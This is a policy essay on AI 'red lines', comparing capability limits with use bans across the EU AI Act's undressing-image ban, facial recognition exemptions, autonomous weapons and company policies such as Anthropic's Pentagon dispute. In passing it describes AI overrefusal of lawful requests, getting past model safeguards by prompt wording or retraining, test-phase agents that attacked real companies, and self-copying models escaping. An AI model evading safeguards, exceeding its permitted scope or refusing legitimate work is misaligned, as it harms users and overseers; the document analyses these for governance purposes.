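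Most of these tools need years of work, but inspections and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a state that wants to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. The US government opposes international rules on AI, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

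### Ten developers or a million employers

The strongest practical argument for capability limits is that regulators have few companies to watch. If about ten companies build models near the frontier, the AI Office's 38 safety staff amount to nearly four per company. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies to every employer, and giving one million of them the same attention would take 3.8 million inspectors.

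To enforce a capability limit, inspectors have to check every frontier developer, and keep checking as each one trains new models. Even if nine out of ten comply, the tenth may have built a model that can help start an epidemic. Regulators can enforce a use ban with random inspections instead. If these find nothing, breaches are probably rare, and each one the inspectors missed will harm a limited number of people.

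Few companies develop frontier models only because training one is so expensive. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That works for new abilities, which usually appear first in those companies' models. But as training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to produce the same abilities, and once one of them publishes its weights, anyone can download and modify the model. Regulators would then have as many people to watch as under a use ban, and probably fewer complaints to guide their investigations.

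## Whether to bind the developer, the deployer or both

A rule that binds developers needs few inspectors, but developers often don't know what their customers are doing. For example, a clinic, a police station and a private laboratory might all rent the same general-purpose model. A psychiatrist deciding whether to discharge a patient asks it whether he is likely to become violent. A detective asks the same question about a man with no criminal record, and gives the model only his age, address and debts. A laboratory technician asks how to grow more of a virus, which both vaccine makers and anyone planning an attack would need to know.

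| Request | Rule for the deployer | Rule for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: will this patient become violent? | Allowed | The model refuses, and the psychiatrist loses a useful opinion |
| Police station: will this man become violent? | Forbidden, if somebody checks what detectives ask | The model refuses |
| Laboratory: how do I grow more virus? | Forbidden only if the purpose is a weapon, and an attacker would ignore the rule | The model refuses, and vaccine makers lose its help |

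The deployer rule works better for the first two requests, because whether to allow them depends on who is asking and why. But every clinic and police station has to know the rule, and someone has to check that they follow it. The developer rule is safer for the third request, because the people it is most important to stop are the least likely to obey a rule addressed to them.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can reduce the damage to lawful users, for example by verifying a laboratory's identity and giving approved customers fuller answers. EU law also makes it hard for a developer to avoid responsibility by not asking. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains the European Commission's proposal for companies that present a system as suitable for almost anything. Feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses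 would count as part of the system's intended purpose, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them.

Many governments choose deployer rules because deployers are the ones they can reach. The 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. These jurisdictions mostly place duties on deployers, buyers and online platforms, though Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding rules for developers.

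A developer rule can also protect people outside the country that made it, but only if it changes the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can easily give extra documents to European customers and sell the same model without them elsewhere. Building a separate model for each market costs far more, so a company that has to make its model safer for Europe may well sell the safer one worldwide.

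Publishing a model's weights weakens rules on both developers and deployers. The developer can still train the model to refuse prohibited requests before release, but it can't vet users afterwards. The deployer rule still binds clinics and police stations, which are easy to find, but a laboratory can run the model privately, with no company recording what its technicians ask. Anyone who modifies the model and offers it to others also becomes a developer, so the developer rule has to cover them too.

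### The Grok scandal

The EU's newest prohibition binds both developers and deployers. A major reason for it was a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed when users of the social network X asked it to.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including about 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated in 11 days.

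The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Any figure in that range is appalling for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum, which the method doesn't support. The nonprofit also did not look at the original photographs or establish who had consented, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

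X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly kept generating undressed images of people. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on such tools. By March 2026 both the Council, which represents member states, and the European Parliament had added one, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

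Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission opened an investigation under that law and has not yet decided the case.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) reply that the platform law mainly deals with how images spread, while a ban could hold companies responsible for tools that create them. In the Grok app, for example, a man can make an image of a woman and send it to her privately without using a social network.

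### What developers may not sell

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, forbids developers from marketing a system in two situations. The first is when the system's purpose is to produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The obvious example is an app that advertises that it can undress anyone. A developer may sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting people, but needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

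The second situation covers systems made for something else, and this is the part aimed at products like Grok. The developer breaks the law if all of these are true:

1. Someone could reasonably have foreseen that the system would produce the forbidden material.
2. The result is reproducible, so it is more than a freak accident.
3. Getting it doesn't require significant technical modification of the system.
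4. The developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The law's preamble suggests safeguards such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. These safeguards must match the state of the art, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. A system that worked as Grok did in January would almost certainly break this rule, since a photograph and a few words were enough to produce a prohibited image.

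In red-line terms, this is close to a behaviour rule. It allows a model to be capable of drawing a naked stranger as long as the model reliably doesn't do so. An inspector can check compliance by making requests and looking at the results, without having to prove the developer's intent or find a victim.

However, the ban covers a much narrower range of images than the counts of Grok's images do. It applies only to realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. If someone alters a colleague's photograph to show her in underwear, the image may be humiliating and would probably be counted as sexualised in a survey, but the ban does not cover it if no intimate parts are visible.

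EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that developers will block too much and harm sex workers, consenting adults and people looking for information about sexual health. The law exempts consensual and medical images, but a general-purpose image tool usually can't determine whether the person in a photograph agreed. A large company risks a fine of 7% of its turnover if it blocks too little, and this law has no penalty for blocking too much. The company will therefore probably refuse many lawful requests, much as the model in the clinic did.

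### What deployers may not do

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to produce the forbidden material. An advertising agency may use an image tool with no safeguards to design posters, even though the developer broke the law by selling it. If the tool unexpectedly produces a nude image of a human model, the agency has not broken the ban. But the agency would break it by getting around a tool's strong safeguards to make such an image.

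| Case | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people | In breach | In breach if it uses the app for that |
| A general tool that undresses people on a plain request | In breach | In breach only if that was its purpose |
| A well-protected tool that gives way to an elaborate new trick | Probably not in breach, if it fixes the problem once reported | In breach |
| A published model that somebody retrains to undress people and sells as an app | The seller of the app is in breach, and the original developer probably isn't | In breach if it uses the app for that |

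The ban on deployers has a large gap, because the typical offender is not a company. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, the Act puts no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph therefore seems to fall outside the ban on deployers. Criminal law may apply to him, and the ban doesn't prevent a prosecution, but the ban itself protects his classmate only through the duties it puts on the developer.

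The AI Act's fines are weakest against small companies. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. The company behind an undressing app with a turnover of €1 million a year could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

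Regulators may achieve more by targeting the companies that help people find these apps. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about the apps. These companies neither develop nor deploy the apps, but removing an app from the two app stores could cut off most of its customers. People can also complain to an authority or go directly to court, and going to court is especially useful in countries that have not yet named an authority.

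### What the guidelines still have to settle

Companies have to obey the ban before they know exactly how the European Commission will interpret it. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Any part of the draft may change before then, and several phrases in the law are ambiguous.

It is unclear how well a safeguard has to work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If people make 100,000 attempts a day to undress someone in an image and a filter stops 99.9% of them, 100 images still get through each day. The filter has greatly reduced the likelihood of the material, but it would be hard to say that it has reliably prevented it.

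It is also unclear what counts as "significant technical modification". A user who gets around a model's refusals by wording a prompt the right way has not modified the system, so the developer has to anticipate simple tricks like that. Retraining a model for weeks is clearly significant. The harder case is the small add-on files that hobbyists share to change what a published image model draws, which can take a few minutes to install. If installing one counts as significant, the developer of an open model complies once it has trained the model to refuse, but if it doesn't count, few open image models could comply.

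BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, warned during the negotiations that the ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted liability to pass to whoever removes the safeguards. EDRi argued that nobody should be liable merely because others can misuse a general-purpose system.

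The legislators partly addressed these concerns. A developer has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble specifically mentions open-source releases. This is fair to a small developer that can't recall its files. But it also lets a company reduce its duty to correct misuse by choosing a kind of release that makes correction impossible. Final guidelines could limit this with a test of whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse before publishing.

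### Autonomous weapons

With weapons that choose their own targets, the forbidden use, attacking people without a human decision, is almost the same thing as the dangerous capability, being able to do so. A drone might find a possible target and then wait for an operator to press a button before attacking. If an engineer deletes that step from the software, the drone looks the same but can attack without the operator.

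If a rule bound only armies, manufacturers could still sell weapons that a software update would make illegal, and an army under pressure might install the update. Binding only manufacturers would miss an army that writes its own software. It could also forbid useful defences, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles and may have no time to wait for human approval. Most of these problems would be dealt with by a rule that forbids armies to let machines select human targets and forbids manufacturers to sell weapons designed to do so. Inspectors would still struggle to verify what software a drone was running in battle.

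Governments haven't agreed even to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but they failed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted talks on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year.

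The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she conceded that it could be seen less favourably. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year.

The talks took place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that requires consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The EU's ban on undressing tools went from negotiating positions in March to a finished law in July, partly because EU countries can outvote a reluctant member. Most countries in Geneva supported work towards a treaty and could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. It might still be better to start now, before autonomous weapons become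 widespread. Activists say that conflict zones have so far seen only a few deployments of armed drones that can strike targets independently.

### AI that poses as a person

The EU divides responsibility for AI impersonation by what each party can do. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks in its output. Deployers have to tell people when content they are shown is a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Jarovsky writes that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

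These are duties to disclose, whereas the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning AI that poses as a human. For an ordinary chatbot, the two rules have nearly the same effect. The clinic's telephone assistant would satisfy both by telling callers that it is an AI, but without that disclosure it would also be posing as a receptionist.

Under the disclosure rule, a company can publish a fake video of a politician if it labels the video properly. A ban on impersonating people without their consent would forbid the video even with a label, and would probably need an exception for satire.

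A developer could train a model never to claim to be human, but novelists and drama teachers sometimes want it to play one. Deployers are better placed to judge when an audience knows the model is pretending. However, the deployers who matter most are fraudsters, and someone who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money will not disclose it. Machine-readable marks added by the developer might help, but the grandmother can't hear them, so her telephone company would have to check for them. A fraudster running a published model could also remove the code that adds the marks.

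### Could the same design limit help with weapons?

The EU's ban on sexual images could be a model for a rule on weapons uplift. The rule would bar a developer from releasing a model that could foreseeably and reproducibly give useful help with a biological weapon if its safeguards were inadequate. A deployer would break the law by using the model to seek that help.

This has advantages over a plain capability red line. Developers could keep training models on biology, the vaccine laboratory could keep using them, and regulators would not have to decide how much biological knowledge a model may contain. The deployer's half would add less, because making such a weapon is already a crime. It might let police act earlier, when the technician has only asked for instructions, but they would have to prove why the technician wanted the virus.

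Safeguards that are adequate for images may be far too weak for weapons. If people make 100,000 attempts to generate images undressing somebody, a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts prevents 99,900 images, which is a huge improvement. But if 1,000 people each try 100 times to get help with a pathogen, about 95 of them will get at least one answer past the same filter, assuming the attempts are independent. Getting an answer doesn't mean having a weapon, but a single working weapon could do more harm than all the images.

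Failures of the safeguard are also harder to detect. Anyone can recognise a forbidden image, but it takes an expert, and possibly a laboratory trial, to tell whether a set of instructions would work. A duty to correct reported misuse does little good if nobody notices the misuse until it has caused an outbreak.

The exception for significant technical modification would be the most dangerous part to copy. If a model's weights are published, an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing, and under the EU's wording the original developer might not have broken the law. The law would then hold the attacker responsible for removing the safeguards, which would not deter someone already planning mass murder. For published models, a weapons rule would therefore have to be based on what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, which makes it a capability red line. For models that stay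 on the developer's servers, the EU's design could work if legislators replaced "adequate" with a strict test result.

Governments outside the EU would first have to create many of the necessary rules and enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other 19 jurisdictions they studied has a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings. They argue that countries can close such gaps domestically without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

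## Exemptions for police, national security and research

When governments ban a use of AI, they usually exempt some users, often including their own agencies. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live cameras to identify people, except for three purposes. The Act does not apply to systems used only by armed forces or intelligence services, or to most research on systems that are not yet on the market.

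### When police may use live cameras

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's ban on live facial recognition covers only systems that identify people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. A supermarket that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves is therefore outside the ban, though the high-risk rules cover it. Police can't escape the ban by adding a short delay, because "real time" includes any processing without significant delay.

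Even if a system meets all four conditions, a country may let its police use it for these purposes:

1. Searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

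*Recital 33* calls these situations "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined". Police can't look for a shoplifter this way or scan a crowd without a target, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. They may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, except when they fear a terrorist attack.

These limits would rule out much of what London's police do with live facial recognition. Many of the people they arrest using it are wanted by the courts, and searching for them would probably not fit any of the three purposes.

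### Getting permission

Before police switch the cameras on, they must register the system in an EU database and assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who will be scanned, for how long and what could go wrong. A judge or an independent administrative authority must then authorise that particular use before it starts. Two trained people must each confirm any match before anyone acts on it. Police must also notify two regulators of every use.

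In an emergency, police may start without permission if it is impossible to get it in time, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results, according to Recital 35, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces.

This urgency clause makes sense for a kidnapping, where someone could die if police had to wait a few hours. It works less well for a demonstration, which may be over before a judge hears about the cameras. If the judge then refused authorisation, the records would be deleted, but anyone who stayed at home to avoid being scanned would already have missed the demonstration. The European Commission recognises in its guidelines that a feeling of constant surveillance can discourage people from assembling.

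### Which countries have passed a law

Police can rely on the Act's three exceptions only if their country passes a law that sets out the permitted purposes, the crimes covered and who gives permission. Countries can also be stricter than the Act. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that they may ban live identification by police completely and extend the ban to private companies.

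Germany has chosen to let its federal police search live footage for certain people. Both houses of its parliament approved a new federal police law on 25 September 2026, after a mishap in a July vote, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The committee version that went to the July vote, set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), allows searches for four groups: people who pose an urgent danger to the state or to someone's life; people who, specific facts suggest, will commit a terrorist offence; victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; and missing people in serious danger.

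That list includes the EU's first two purposes but not the third. Police could not search for a man wanted for a murder committed last year unless he was about to kill someone else. A court must order each search, for at most 72 hours at a time, so a 30-day operation would need one order and nine extensions. In an emergency, senior officials can order a search, but their order lapses unless a court confirms it within 24 hours. This is stricter than the EU rule, which sets a deadline for applying to the court but not for the court's decision.

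The same text contains a second power with far fewer safeguards. It allows software to scan station camera footage for weapons, movements that suggest a crime, and people who need help. If officers confirm a danger, the software can mark the person and follow them through the available camera feeds. The software may not use biometric data to identify them, so the EU's ban on identification seems not to apply, and the text does not require a court order for this tracking.

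Schwarzbeck's commentary on the vote, *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (2026), argues that automated surveillance tools like these have no place in a democracy. He writes that only Mannheim had such cameras until about a year before the vote, and that they have since spread. The Bundesrat (2026), the upper house, has also asked for the Federal Criminal Police Office to have the power to identify people live, to prevent international terrorism.

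Italy is harder to classify. In July a European Commission spokesperson said of the Italian government's facial recognition plans that there was "a clear ban" on tracking people in public spaces, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The cabinet approved an amended facial recognition decree on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

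*Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes rules that cover only recorded footage. Under these rules, police may film squares, stadiums and marches, but may run facial recognition only after a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. Yet *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that Italy was using live recognition. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, so it is unclear whether Italy has a law that meets the Act's conditions for live facial recognition.

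Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition at banned Pride marches would be a clearer violation of EU rules if police used the technology live, because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes on the EU's list.

### Searches of recorded footage

The Act's strict limits apply only to live camera footage. Police who search recordings later don't need one of the three purposes, and AlgorithmWatch complains that suspicion of any crime is enough.

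| Police want to find | With live cameras | In recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| An abducted child | Allowed, with authorisation | Allowed |
| A murder suspect | Allowed, with authorisation, if national law includes this purpose | Allowed |
| A shoplifter | Banned | Allowed |
| Everyone who attended a peaceful protest | Banned | Not allowed without a link to a crime |

The uses in the right-hand column are subject to the Act's procedural rules for high-risk systems. EDRi argues that countries must also update their national laws before police can lawfully search recordings, which would amount to a ban until they do. Campaigners could use this argument in court, but legislators could easily end the ban by updating the law.

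Searches of recordings can reasonably be treated more leniently because police are usually investigating a crime that has already happened and have time to check a match. However, recordings also let police look into the past. If a city's cameras capture 100,000 faces a day and police keep the footage for a year, one search can cover 36.5 million sightings. Italy's decree requires police to delete footage after seven days, which would reduce that to 700,000. A deletion rule like this may protect more people than the ban on live cameras does, because it limits what any later search can find.

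### National security and defence

The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency can therefore use such a system for live facial recognition without an impact assessment, a judge's permission or an entry in the database, unless another law requires them.

The Act's national security exemption covers systems used only for that purpose. In the Commission's example, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, a company that sells facial recognition for both policing and national security must make sure the product complies with the Act. But a system built for a single intelligence agency is outside the Act even if a private company built it. An outsider would find it hard to check whether an agency uses a system only for national security.

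Governments insisted on these exemptions while negotiating the Act. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights* reports that governments in the Council wanted several exceptions for police, while some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban facial recognition altogether. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation that found France led the push for the exemptions, with support from Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria. It warns that police could use the national security exemption to put climate demonstrations under biometric surveillance.

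The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar gap. Countries that join don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence.

### The same gaps in a capability red line

Governments haven't yet negotiated the capability limits that campaigners propose, so the limits don't have exemptions like these, but governments would probably ask for some. The Beijing scientists wanted to forbid models that can break into computers on their own, but a defence ministry could use one to find weaknesses in its own networks or to attack an enemy's. A state laboratory that prepares for biological attacks might want a model that can analyse them.

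If the exemption copied the AI Act's wording, it would depend on whether a model was used only for defence. The limit would still apply to a model that a developer sold to both banks and armies. But the developer could train a separate version without refusals for the army, and that version would be exempt.

Research is the other likely exemption. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The idea is that the Act regulates products, and an unfinished model isn't one yet. The exemption is a problem if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the summer of 2026.

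Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts those incidents outside the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees, arguing that the Act may cover models a company never releases. This matters for the Hugging Face break-in because, as she notes, a model that OpenAI kept for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in it.

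The exemption ends when a company puts a system into service, and the Commission's guidelines say this can include developing or deploying it in-house. They also say the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that agents which attacked real companies were in real-world conditions, whatever their developer intended. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a laboratory test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. It could also argue that a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU.

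The regulator's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since an exemption for laboratory work makes sense only while the work stays in the laboratory. The companies may be right about the wording, but the exemption should still not apply to any model that was already on the market when it was tested, because it covers only what happens before a model goes on the market.

The Council of Europe's convention handles this better. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under this kind of rule, regulators could ask whether a test endangered outsiders without first deciding whether the model was a product.

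### The case for exemptions

Governments have a legal reason to exempt national security, because the EU's treaties leave it to the member states, and practical reasons as well. A parent whose child has been abducted would want police to use every camera in the city, and a ban without exceptions would forbid it. The SPD-Fraktion's *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), a statement by one of Germany's governing parties, says the new police law will make railway stations safer and replace powers that date from 1994. Italy's deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, stresses that "the machine decides nothing" and that prosecutors and judges stay in charge.

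The case for exempting research is even stronger. Developers can't find out whether a model is dangerous without testing it, and they may have to switch off its safeguards to do so. A red line on hacking capabilities with no research exemption would bar Britain's AI Security Institute from keeping a model that can hack, even to study how to stop it.

Critics reply that these exemptions excuse the users who can do the most harm. A shop that misidentifies someone can throw them out, but police can jail them and an intelligence agency can put them on a secret list. AlgorithmWatch accepts that national security can justify an exception, but it opposes a blanket exemption and wants each case judged against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also notes that the ban on using biometric data to infer people's race, beliefs or sexual orientation doesn't apply to law enforcement.

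Police may use live identification to search for someone who is merely suspected of a crime, but the crime has to be on the list and serious enough, and a judge or independent authority normally has to agree first. A critical paper published by the Bundestag therefore overstates the case when it cites this power as evidence that extensive exceptions largely cancel the ban. The criticism is more justified for national security, where no such conditions apply.

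### Which kind of ban loses more

Exemptions to a use ban mostly leave the rest of the ban intact. If an intelligence agency scans people in one square, the ban still protects people in every other square from scanning by their local police. The harm falls mainly on the people scanned, and a court or a later government can stop the scanning.

Exemptions weaken a capability red line more than a ban on a use, because an exempt model can endanger people far from the laboratory that holds it. Suppose ten developers could each build a model able to copy itself, and each model had a 2% chance a year of escaping or being stolen. The chance of at least one getting out would be about 18% a year. A red line that exempted two defence laboratories would reduce that chance to about 4%. But if all ten developers took defence contracts and qualified for the exemption, the red line would not reduce the risk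 at all. A rival government that learned of the exempt laboratories would also have a reason to build its own.

A general research exemption would do even more damage. It would exempt almost everything that a limit on recursive self-improvement is meant to cover, because using AI to improve AI is research by definition. It would weaken the ban on live facial recognition far less, because scanning a crowd is the banned use itself rather than a step towards it.

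Exemptions could therefore do more damage to capability red lines than to use bans, although they have weakened use bans more so far because legislators have passed more of those. Legislators could avoid the worst of the damage to capability red lines by licensing dangerous research instead of exempting it. A licence could require a sealed test environment, outside evaluators and prompt reports of accidents, much as Germany's police need a court order that expires after 72 hours. Defence laboratories would resist outside evaluators, but a government could use inspectors with security clearance.

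## Company moratoria, usage policies and safety frameworks

Some AI companies have also restricted themselves, either by refusing to sell a product for a particular use or by promising to hold back models that become too dangerous. A company can make or withdraw such a promise in a day, without waiting for a legislature.

### Three pauses on sales to police

Over four days in June 2020, while Americans were protesting the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted their facial recognition businesses.

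| Company | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition software | In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract for a British Home Office system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of its face-matching service, Rekognition, for one year | In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely; its terms cover criminal investigations by police departments and exempt searches for missing people |
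| Microsoft | Selling facial recognition to US police departments until a federal law regulated it | Congress has not passed such a law; in 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

IBM argued that the British contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and the Home Office would not use it for mass surveillance. That may be literally true, but many people who applauded IBM in 2020 probably thought it had stopped helping police match faces.

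These pauses probably cost the companies little revenue, because police bought most of their face-matching software from specialists such as Idemia, Cognitec and Clearview AI. Those firms kept selling it. The wrongful arrests of Randal Reid and Porcha Woodruff came after the three announcements.

Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition until Congress regulates the technology. The pause has been unusually durable because Microsoft does not control that condition and has no excuse to resume sales until it is met.

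### Dropping emotion analysis

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing job applicants' faces. A privacy group had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, and HireVue's own research had found that analysing faces added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. Microsoft withdrew its emotion-reading feature in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. It gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature and kept the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people.

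Neither company gave up much, since one had found the feature nearly useless and the other had many more profitable products. Their decisions did not bind competitors, and vendors were still advertising emotion dashboards for call centres in 2026.

### Usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a company's terms that lists what customers may not do with its AI. It works like a private use ban that the company both writes and enforces. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks the policy, but only if it detects the violation.

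Google and OpenAI have both loosened their policies against military work. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons. When they made these changes, both companies had competitors that wanted defence contracts.

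### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The agencies' terms of use were looser than the public ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change a model or switch it off once the military had it.

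In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Opponents of police facial recognition make similar arguments about the technology's failures and its use for surveillance.

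Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

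Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stayed in force.

As Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, the department had issued two designations under different statutes. The company therefore challenged them in two courts, which disagreed with each other.

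In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The evidence of sabotage risk was a four-page memo. Two days after the date on the memo, the official who wrote it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also said that the department could choose another supplier.

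The federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented.

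On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

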